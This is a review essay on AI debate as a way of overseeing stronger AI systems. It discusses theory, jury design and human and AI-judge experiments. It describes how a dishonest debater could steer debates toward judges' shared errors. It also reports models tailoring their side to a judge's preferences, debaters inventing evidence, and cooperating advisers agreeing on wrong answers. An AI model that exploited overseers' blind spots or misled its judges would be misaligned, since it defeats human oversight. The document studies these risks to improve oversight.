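The new protocol's weakness appears when A is honest. Suppose all 1,000 final claims are true. A dishonest B can give the same estimates as before, asserting that one of the ten subclaims is false, then putting the claims below it at 99% and 99.9%. B is completely wrong about the answer, but its estimate for the claim that a person finally checks is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so A gains only 0.001 for telling the truth.

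The paper therefore requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors about subclaims don't add up to a large error about the conclusion. If every subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is small. B can then deny the conclusion only by being substantially wrong about at least one subclaim, which gives A an error to expose.

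The paper's example is whether most studies show that a drug works. Suppose 800 of 1,200 studies find that it does. To remove that majority, critics would have to overturn 200 of the 800, or one in four, so ρ is 4. If the favourable studies made up only 51% of the total, overturning one in 51 of them would be enough, so ρ would be 51. Whether an argument is stable can therefore depend on how one-sided the evidence is, even when the question and the type of evidence stay the same.

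Debate works badly for arguments in which every step must be right. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. When an argument has ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10, so three rounds require about 1,000 debates, which is no better than guessing where the error is. With a ρ of 4, three rounds would require about 64.

A mathematical proof usually has this structure. So does a claim that a program has no security holes, since one hole makes it false. A long plan may have it too, if it succeeds only when every stage goes as predicted. A programmer might make a more stable case that code works by running many tests, because the case would still hold if any one test were in doubt. But the tests support a weaker conclusion than that the code has no bugs.

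The paper suggests checking mathematical subclaims with a computer proof checker such as Lean and using prover-estimator debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This seems sensible, but many practical questions combine both kinds of reasoning. For example, a medical conclusion might draw on dozens of trials and also depend on one assumption about how the drug acts.

When the prover has no stable argument, the protocol tends to reject its answer, even if both debaters know that the answer is true. Its designers consider this the safer mistake, and for training they are probably right. The protocol protects the judge from deception by rewarding neither fragile but sound arguments nor obfuscated ones. It doesn't solve Barnes and Christiano's original problem of telling the two apart.

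### When every judge makes the same mistake

So far, we have assumed that the person who checks the last claim is reliable. Theorems about debate can still hold despite some human error if the errors are random, because asking more people averages them out. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) describes as the basis for many AI methods that combine the votes of several models.

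Suppose 60% of people share a misconception about the claim. A single judge would be wrong 60% of the time, but a majority of 101 judges would be wrong about 98% of the time, so adding judges makes the verdict worse. Some errors in judging debates have a consistent direction. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that tactics such as padding and jargon moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

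Errors that people share are more dangerous in a debate because the debaters control the argument. If people consistently misjudge 1% of possible claims, they will be wrong about 1% of claims chosen at random, but a debater that can predict those errors may be able to steer most of its debates towards them. Protocols that reduce a long argument to one claim are especially vulnerable because that claim decides the whole debate.

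The mathematics of debate doesn't remove this problem. Its theorems generally treat human judgment as an oracle, or black box, so they need to hold when everyone in the game can consult the same black box. Complexity theorists call this property "relativising". It is also a reason to use competing debaters rather than cooperating advisers. In ordinary complexity theory, two cooperating advisers who cannot communicate with each other can convince a judge of extremely difficult claims, but this method fails when some steps depend on a black box. Two competing debaters can still achieve the same result if they can cross-examine each other.

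However, these theorems also treat every answer from the black box as correct. If most people would wrongly approve a contract clause, a debate that predicts their approval has succeeded by the theorems' standard. Prover-estimator debate has the same limitation. In the last round, B does best by predicting what the human judge will say, even if B knows the judge is wrong.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes the full reasoning process people would follow if they had unlimited time from the debate protocol, which lets them skip most of that process. The full process includes when to consult a person, how to train the judges and whether to hear counterarguments. If it is badly designed, even a perfect protocol would reproduce its mistakes. Irving discusses ways to make the process tolerate a limited rate of human error, ε. In a comment on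 the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what value ε should have. This is difficult because the biases that matter most may be ones that people have not noticed in themselves.

### Why the make-up of a jury matters

One possible defence is to use judges who make different mistakes, an approach for which Voudouris and colleagues made the theoretical case in 2026. In Carro and colleagues' summary, judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may reduce that risk, but a majority vote among judges with the same bias preserves that bias however many vote.

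Diversity can make a jury more accurate. Suppose three judges decide by majority vote, and each misjudges 10% of claims. If they all misjudge the same claims, the jury is also wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If no two judges misjudge the same claim, the majority is always right.

AI judges' errors may not be independent, particularly when the judges are copies of one model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one small model's accuracy was 46.3% with a single vote and 48.2% with a majority of five. Using different models should help if they make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may well make the same ones.

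Diversity also offers less protection against a debater that looks for the jury's weak points. Even if judges' errors are independent, such a debater can still search for the 2.8% of claims that mislead two judges. Voudouris and colleagues therefore argue that it is crucial to know how a jury performs on the worst claims a debater could lead it to, as well as on typical ones. They leave open how to weigh judges' confidence, what kinds of diversity matter, whether judges should discuss a case before voting, and whether to mix people with AI models. Carro's team tested several of these choices, but only with debaters arguing assigned statements, so the tests could not measure how a jury would perform against a debater that searches for its weak points.

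Even a jury without blind spots would guarantee only a correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not determine which true things the debaters say or how they frame them.

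## Do people judge more accurately after reading an AI debate?

The first experiments with human judges gave conflicting results. Parrish and colleagues tested short debates in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), then added a second turn in a follow-up that year. Neither version made people more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that human judges were right ten percentage points more often with debate than with consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues also found gains. Their human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

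In both successful experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Suppose the question is whether the captain in a science-fiction story knew what the ship was carrying. A judge who hasn't read the story can only guess. One debater quotes a line in which the captain inspects the crates, and the other looks for a line that suggests the captain didn't know. After a few rounds, the judge has seen the most relevant sentences in a long story, and may do much better than chance without being good at spotting bad arguments. Quanta Magazine reports that some of Khan's judges could also see verified quotations from the text. This prevents debaters from inventing lines, much as the players in the 2018 image game could reveal only genuine pixels.

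The hidden text is probably not the whole explanation, because Parrish's team used the same collection of long reading passages as Khan's. A single turn of debate may have conveyed too little of the text to help. Parrish's team also tested debate against a baseline of no arguments, while Michael's team tested it against consultancy, which is easier to beat.

Readers also have no reason to hold firm beliefs about a story they have never seen. On many important questions, people already have an opinion, and a debate has to change that opinion if it is wrong. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to revise an existing belief.

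### COVID-19 claims and people with firm views

To find people who already had strong opinions about COVID-19, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States. They selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Both groups judged claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of hospital patients.

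In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. Both copies could cite web pages from a pool that included misinformation, but the judge could not open the pages. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
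| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The researchers emphasise its advantage over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the sceptics' figure is small enough to be due to chance. About half of the mainstream judges' advantage exists because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant wrongly contradicted judges who had started with the right answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Sceptics may have been warier of an AI adviser, though the experiment cannot show this.

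Debate also improved calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Consultancy made it worse, mainly because judges became very confident in wrong answers.

Some of debate's ten-point overall advantage over consultancy could come from how the judges were selected. The researchers ran the consultancy sessions first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher, at 63.2% against 61.4%, but careful people may also make better use of arguments. The seven-point rise comes from comparing the same judges before and after the debates, but these judges were unusually conscientious, so it may not apply to people in general.

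Rahman's team also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so the results aren't direct evidence about how people judge. About four in five of these claims were true. As with the COVID-19 claims, consultants arguing for the wrong answer sharply reduced the AI judges' accuracy, and debate gave steadier results.

### Ten unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The little-known technologies they asked about included nuclear fusion, mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), 3D-printed organs and quantum computers. There were ten subjects with ten questions each. Each person judged only one session, so nobody could improve with practice.

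The researchers built the questions around general misconceptions. For example, a person who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false alternative is that the government only funded exploratory research. The researchers randomly removed some responses when needed to balance right and wrong beliefs. This let them measure how often a debate corrects a mistake and how often it creates one.

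Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. The main debate experiment was the one in which accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, it slipped from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 | 41 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
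| Right afterwards | 53 | 39 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 out of 100 | 57 and 73 out of 100 |

After reading the debates, people corrected nineteen mistakes and made four new ones, which is good evidence that the debates helped them judge more accurately. If they had just guessed again, they would have made far more new mistakes. In consultancy, the corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out, yet people became more confident than they did after a debate.

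Even so, 39 of the 92 debate judges ended up with the wrong answer. People who began with the mistaken general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4% correct. This accuracy is far too low to rely on debate for verdicts on technical questions.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is also less certain than the two before-and-after results suggest. The two groups' final accuracy differed by nine points, which could easily be due to chance with groups of this size. Their changes in accuracy differed by about 19 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. The team also wrote the statements itself and did not have specialists verify them.

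#### Related questions

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. For example, after reading about the ban on supersonic flights, they might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The uncertainty range for the second figure was 49% to 67%, so the result could be due to chance.

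The benefit may carry over, as Carro's team suggests, but the experiment was too small to tell. The team points to a final score almost the same as in the main experiment, yet the true difference between the two scores could be more than ten points in either direction. People who started with the correct general belief also did slightly worse on the second question, at 70.7% against 73.2%.

#### Confidence and voting

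Across several of the debate experiments, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or higher out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. But they made up only 28% of the judges and were still overconfident. A developer could use such a threshold to decide which verdicts to keep for training and which to review further.

After the experiments, the researchers also sorted 216 people who had read the same debates into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. A simple majority was right in 31 groups before the debate and 45 afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the figures to 33 (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%). This was the highest final accuracy of any method, but it beat the simple majority by only two groups. Most of the improvement came from reading the debate, since both voting rules were right in fewer than half the groups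 beforehand.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. When small groups talked for a few minutes after a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Theoretical arguments for juries depend on members making different mistakes, but people who have just read the same debate may well make the same ones.

### AI judges given the same debates

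Both teams also gave their debates to AI judges. In Carro's experiments, the results depended heavily on the model.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues think a debate could add little for most of the models because they had already learned the relevant facts in training. The contrast with people is therefore hard to interpret, since the human judges started at 41% and the large models at 85% or more.

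To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed models to adopt mistaken general beliefs. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate, but GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. But a model that kept its wrong answer may have been following the instruction to adopt mistaken beliefs rather than failing to recognise the better argument.

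Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. These simulated judges reached 78.5% accuracy when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they did not. The real people reached 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a profile reached 69.8%. It is unclear why giving a model people's beliefs, half of them sceptical, should make it more accurate.

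The simulated judges also predicted people's decisions poorly, so researchers still need human participants to learn how a debate affects people. After a debate, a simulated judge agreed with the corresponding human 66.1% of the time. Two judges with those accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated.

### Showing arguments for both answers to people who use an AI adviser

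Ordinary users usually ask an AI model a question, get an answer that is probably right, and decide whether to rely on it, rather than judging a formal debate. The danger is over-reliance, which means accepting the answer even when it is wrong. Showing users the case for each possible answer might encourage them to reconsider.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people. Each answered four two-option questions, on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Everyone could question a chatbot running GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those in use today. Half of the participants first read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers.

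People who read both arguments relied less on the AI. Someone who started out undecided would have moved to about 74% confidence in the AI's answer after reading the arguments, compared with 83% without them. People who read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis.

Overall, however, the arguments did not reliably improve accuracy. It was 73% with them and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's answer every time. When an adviser is usually right, more doubt helps people catch some errors but also leads them to reject some correct answers. The arguments also made calibration worse, whereas Rahman's team found that debate improved it.

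This is a harder test than consultancy because the adviser is usually right, and it is closer to how people use AI. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Participants in the experiment could still ask the chatbot for its answer, though, so arguments did not entirely replace a recommendation.

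The researchers examined 72 conversations in which people answered correctly even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person drew out a contradiction or combined information from several questions. In another 20, the chatbot simply gave the correct answer during the conversation. Active questioning seems to have helped some people, but it takes effort.

Participants took about seven minutes per question, but the researchers did not report separate times for the two groups, so it is unclear how much effort the opposing arguments themselves require. In Rahman's experiment, debate and consultancy sessions both took around 11 minutes, so a second speaker added little or no time. Eleven minutes is still much longer than most people would spend checking an everyday answer. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study on more controversial subjects, in which Shi and colleagues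 showed people AI-written debates between several characters. The debates changed beliefs no more than ordinary search results did, but they offered some protection to people strongly prone to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

### Do readers reward truth or persuasion?

A more basic objection to debate is that readers may choose the more persuasive side, whether or not it is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to take this seriously. In 18,978 text conversations, AI models and human persuaders tried to change people's views, mostly on British policy questions. The AI models moved opinion by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters remained less persuasive than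 the AI that had beaten them, even after it coached them.

The AI models' persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of mind. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims the partner made.

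These conversations had only one persuader, as in consultancy. Recchia and colleagues report that with this setup, judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate, because half of the consultants were wrong.

Some evidence suggests that AI persuades people less in daily life than in experiments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single, openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. They conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users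 into such conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world.

This is less reassuring for debate, because a judge has agreed to consider openly persuasive arguments, the situation in which Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found the large effect. In Hackenburg's follow-up, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That fading doesn't help much in a debate, because the judge gives a verdict straight away and a developer could use the verdict for training long before the effect wears off.

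Knowing that a speaker is trying to persuade you may offer some protection against being swayed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced a chatbot's effect by an estimated two points or more on each of 60 British policy questions. Debate judges may have similar protection because they know from the start that both sides are trying to win.

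Even an honest debater has to persuade the judge, so persuasion is not itself a fault. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Whether debate makes people's judgments more accurate depends on whether true answers have an advantage when both sides are trying to persuade.

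### Does an opponent cancel the effect?

Judges' accuracy rose in the experiments by Rahman's and Carro's teams, so the side arguing for the truth had at least a modest advantage. If two equally persuasive speakers had cancelled each other out, judges would have kept their original opinions and accuracy would have stayed the same.

The opponent mainly stopped judges who were already right from switching to the wrong answer. In Carro's experiments, 4 of the 38 people who were right before a debate switched (11%), compared with 18 of the 41 who were right before a consultancy, which had no opponent (44%). Fewer switched after a debate even though every debate judge heard a case for the false answer, while consultants argued for it only about half the time. The opponent did not make corrections more common. Of the people who started out wrong, 35% changed to the right answer after a debate and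 41% after a consultancy.

Rahman and colleagues found much the same. Among judges who were unsure of a correct initial answer, 12% abandoned it after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. Among those who were very sure, the figures were 13% and 27%. For judges who started out wrong, the two methods did not differ reliably at any level of confidence. Mainstream judges accounted for most of debate's advantage in preserving correct answers, while sceptics changed their answers in similar ways under both methods.

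Debate therefore seems better at protecting correct beliefs than at correcting false ones. It would be useful when a persuasive model might undermine a reader's already reasonable view. It would help less when most judges share a misconception, and could even make them more confident in it.

The protection may also depend on the debaters being evenly matched. In each experiment, the debaters were copies of the same model, and Carro's word limit gave both sides roughly equal room for claims. Hackenburg's results suggest that this limit matters, because a side allowed to make three times as many claims might win on the number of claims alone. Neither experiment trained its debaters against the judges, so the debaters had not learned which false claims people were most likely to believe.

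## When does debate help a weaker AI judge?

Training a model takes far more verdicts than people could supply. Rahman's participants needed eleven minutes per debate, and at that rate 100,000 verdicts would take one person about nine years of full-time work. Elasky and colleagues add that developers usually collect human ratings in advance, so the ratings fit the model less well as it changes during training. Large-scale training on debates would therefore rely mostly on AI judges, which would usually be weaker than the debaters.

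### When the judge has all the information

Until 2024, most of the evidence for debate came from questions about a text that the judge could not read. Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate would also help a judge that had the same information as the debaters but less skill. They used 128 two-option questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. Five sets, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, had no article, and one set used images that the judge could also see. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

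Debate beat consultancy on every type of question, but its advantage over direct answering mostly disappeared when there was no article. On those questions, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. On image questions, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

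Three rounds of debate were no better than one, and asking the judges to reason in writing before deciding either had no effect or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training partly explains these results, since developers train models to answer questions much more than to assess arguments. They suggest that practice at judging debates might help.

They also examined cases in which the stronger model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text questions without an article, that answer was right 84% of the time. A judge that heard only this model tended to accept its answer, right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. If the model is right on 84 questions out of 100, and an opponent leads the judge to reject four of the 16 wrong answers and four of the right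 ones, accuracy stays the same. In the experiment, judges were generally no more accurate with an opponent than without one, and the weaker judges were less accurate with one.

### A critic for code and puzzles

Elasky's team returned to this problem in 2026 with stronger models and a different format. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it. A critic, played by the same model, reads the solution and says whether it agrees, so it never has to attack an answer it considers right. Each then makes two speeches, and a weaker judge model, which sees the whole problem and the solution, decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

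The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A computer can check the answers to both. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. Plain accuracy can be high even for a judge that approves everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

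| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67%, 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
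| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

The gain for the first pairing is given as a range because it depended on the judge's instructions. Simpler instructions improved the verdicts the judge reached without a critic, so adding a critic raised the score by 7.3 points instead of 14.0. The researchers consider the smaller figure more reliable.

In the three pairings that benefited, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often. This is useful for training because approving a wrong answer reinforces flawed work, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser did not produce the same gain, so extra computing power alone does not explain the benefit.

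Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the later speeches, the judges in these three pairings reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. In the theory of debate, the two sides narrow their disagreement over many rounds, but a critic of a computer program can often settle the matter at once by naming an input on which the program fails. Elasky and colleagues recommend a shorter procedure for such tasks, consisting of an answer, one independent critique and a verdict. They did not test whether the later speeches would be useful in training.

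### What the critic and the judge each need

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions that explain why only some pairings benefited. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says.

The test of the first condition compared the critic's macro-F1 with the judge's when the judge saw only the problem and the solution. The critic scored clearly higher in the three pairings that benefited. In the other two, it scored slightly lower than the judge or less than one point higher. The critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

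The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's objections instead of treating them as testimony. Suppose the critic says that a program crashes when its input is an empty list. The judge can work through the code with an empty list, or it can simply pick between one side's claim that the program works and the other's that it crashes. As the last column of the table shows, the two judges that did not benefit checked much less often when a critic was present. The criticism seems to have replaced their own checking.

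Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings cannot establish a general rule. In each pairing, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so it is unclear whether one alone would be enough. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable, and general ability might explain both the better critics and the more careful judges. Other experiments fit the idea that a judge can be too weak to benefit. Gemma 7B did badly with debate in Kenton's tests, and the small Gemma model in Carro's 2026 experiments lost 25 points.

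In the pairings that benefited, the judges' scores ended up within three points of the critic's own, so a developer could have used the critic's opinion directly with almost the same result. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic might be dishonest, but these critics had no training that rewarded them for misleading anyone. The experiment shows that a weaker judge can make use of a good critic, but it doesn't show whether the judge could resist one that was trying to mislead it.

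### How wide can the gap be?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) paired 13 models in every combination of judge and debater. In each debate, two copies of one model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The paper measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two AI responses. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often users will prefer each one.

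More capable judges made better decisions on three of the four question sets. More capable debaters did not mislead judges more often, as one would expect when the same model argues both sides, because extra skill helps both the true answer and the false one. Kenton's team had found that stronger debaters made judges a little more accurate, mainly on questions about an article the judge couldn't read.

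These trends would be reassuring if the judge could improve along with the debaters, but the outlook is much worse when the debaters are far stronger than the judge. Engels and colleagues estimate that a judge would be right 51.7% of the time with debaters rated 400 points above it. In chess, a player with that advantage would win about ten games for every one it lost. Debate's lead over the other three oversight games in the study, which had success rates between 9 and 14%, is misleading because a debate judge can score 50% by guessing, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other games.

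The estimate is rough because it extends fitted trend lines and uses only 20 questions from each set, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Still, Elasky's conditions suggest why a wide gap might cause problems. A much stronger critic has more knowledge that the judge lacks, but the judge may also be less able to check the critic's claims.

### Do models argue better for what they believe?

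Most experiments assign one debater the wrong answer to test the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a model that believes the wrong answer isn't lying when it defends that answer, and may argue just as well as its opponent.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues measured models' beliefs before having them debate. They put 300 moral dilemmas and disputed questions to four models, five times each. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers even after rewording. The models then debated one another, with the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs.

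This result supports the claim behind debate, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, so its opinions probably decided many of the debates. If the debaters held similar opinions, a model defending its own belief was often also defending what the judge already thought. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment could not measure whether the judge became more accurate.

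Carro and colleagues also asked a GPT-5 model to compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief, without saying which was which. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant, and found that they offered more evidence. The researchers suggest a parallel with people, who often tell longer and more elaborate stories when they lie, but doubt that it carries over to AI. If the finding holds, training that rewards well-constructed arguments could favour arguments the debater doesn't believe, even though debaters win less often with them.

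Letting debaters choose their side doesn't guarantee sincerity either. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the models' beliefs, the models often switched to the side the judge would prefer. In one example, a model that put duty above retribution had to persuade a judge described as vindictive. Without such a description, the models rarely abandoned their beliefs.

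Speaking order also mattered. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings. Kenton's team had found that turn order did not significantly affect accuracy on questions with right answers. The bias may be stronger on matters of opinion, though the studies also used different judges, which could explain the difference.

### Would cooperation work better?

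Some researchers think the problem is competition between debaters, because it rewards a debater for defending an answer even after it has seen a good argument against it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AI advisers who disagree try to find the truth together. In each turn, they identify the "crux", the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

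The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which two models had disagreed and exactly one was right, so choosing between the two answers at random would score 50%. In the debate condition, both models had to keep defending their original answers.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
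| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who never interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser's own answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Cooperation clearly beat debate, which did no better than a coin toss. But on average, always accepting the stronger model's answer would have worked slightly better than cooperation. Cooperation beat that rule only with GLM and Kimi. With GPT-4o and Claude, it did worse than showing the judge two separate opinions.

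The judge also contributed very little. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. When the advisers agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, nothing in the process was likely to correct it. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate, perhaps because they could learn from the disagreement.

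Competition also did badly in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a study of error detection. Pairs of models looked for mistakes in GPT-4's responses. In one format they argued for opposing verdicts, in another they sought consensus, and in a third they worked together to add missing evidence and acknowledge each other's good points. The scores, out of 100, gave more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms.

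GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone. When it worked with Llama 3.1 and also acted as the judge, it scored 62.1 in the competitive format, 82.1 in the consensus format and 83.5 in the collaborative format. Competing debaters misread the task's requirements, invented evidence and made overconfident claims. Models seeking consensus tended to drop important disagreements, and a stronger model would sometimes give up a correct answer to match a weaker one. Collaboration avoided most of these problems, but when the partners were about equally capable, it beat the better single model by only 2.6 and 2.1 points. With a much weaker partner, GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse than it had alone.

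Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why competition can fail. In their model, debaters can say anything without penalty, and in one possible equilibrium their statements carry no information about the right answer. A sensible judge would then ignore them and do no better than without the debate. This conflicts with Irving and colleagues' hope that debaters would be honest at every equilibrium. However, the model leaves out the central feature of Irving and colleagues' proposal, a judge that can check the decisive step.

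These failures may come less from competition than from making models defend answers they would otherwise give up. When both of Chen's competing debaters initially reached the same verdict, one of them still had to argue against it. The debaters did better when the researchers skipped those cases, but they still trailed the collaborative format. Elasky's critic, by contrast, could agree with the proposer, and debate helped in three of five pairings. This can't be the whole explanation, because Jiang's debaters started out defending their own answers and still did badly.

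A more important difference for safety is that cooperation assumes honest advisers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that debate is just as vulnerable to dishonest ones. That seems too pessimistic, because debate at least gives an opponent a reason to expose a lie. Two cooperating models that share a mistake or a dishonest aim can agree with each other, and the judge will probably accept what they say. Cooperation looks promising for combining the knowledge of trustworthy models, but researchers proposed debate for models that nobody yet has reason to trust.

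### Questions without an answer key

A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a puzzle grid is correct, but developers most need help with judgments that no computer can check, such as whether a research plan is good. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic might help there too, for example by pointing out a hidden confounding factor in an experiment, but they did not test this.

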